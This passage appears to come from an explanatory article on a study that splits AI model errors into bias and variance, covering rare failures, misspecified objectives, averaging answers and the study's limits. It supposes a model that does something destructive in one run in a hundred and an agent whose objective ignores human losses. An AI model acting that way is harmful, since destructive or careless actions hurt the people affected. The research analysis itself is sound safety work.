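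The measure is also hard to interpret for rare failures. Suppose a model handles a situation safely in 99 runs out of 100 and does something destructive in the other. If safe runs score 1 and destructive runs score 0, the mean squared error is 0.01, the bias² is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. Variance makes up 99 per cent of the error, so the incoherence is 99 per cent, whatever caused the failure. This may also explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's finding that its more capable models behave more consistently when it reruns a scenario, because a model can do the same thing in nearly every run and still have errors that are almost entirely variance.

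Bias doesn't have to come from a wrong goal, either. KataGo's misjudgement of encircled stones and the Castle Bravo planners' omission of the lithium reaction were both systematic errors, though neither's goal was in question. The researchers divide bias into a model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what people intended. They worry that if the objective was badly chosen, the second part would come to dominate as greater capability shrank the other sources of error. An agent whose training left out human losses would be an example.

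The distinction between bias and variance still helps in deciding how an agent should check its work. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. With the third gate program, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and leave the bias² at 1. The researchers note that this is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent usually can't undo and repeat. But a planner can compare 30 independent drafts before anyone pours concrete. That would catch a slip that occurs in one draft, but not a hazard that all 30 leave out.

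The study has other limits. It needed tasks with a definite right answer, and none of them involved a catastrophe. The team did the research in summer 2025, with models much weaker than Mythos Preview. Researchers could extend the planted-flaw experiment described earlier by having a newer agent review the same plan many times, to see whether it misses a given flaw every time or only sometimes.
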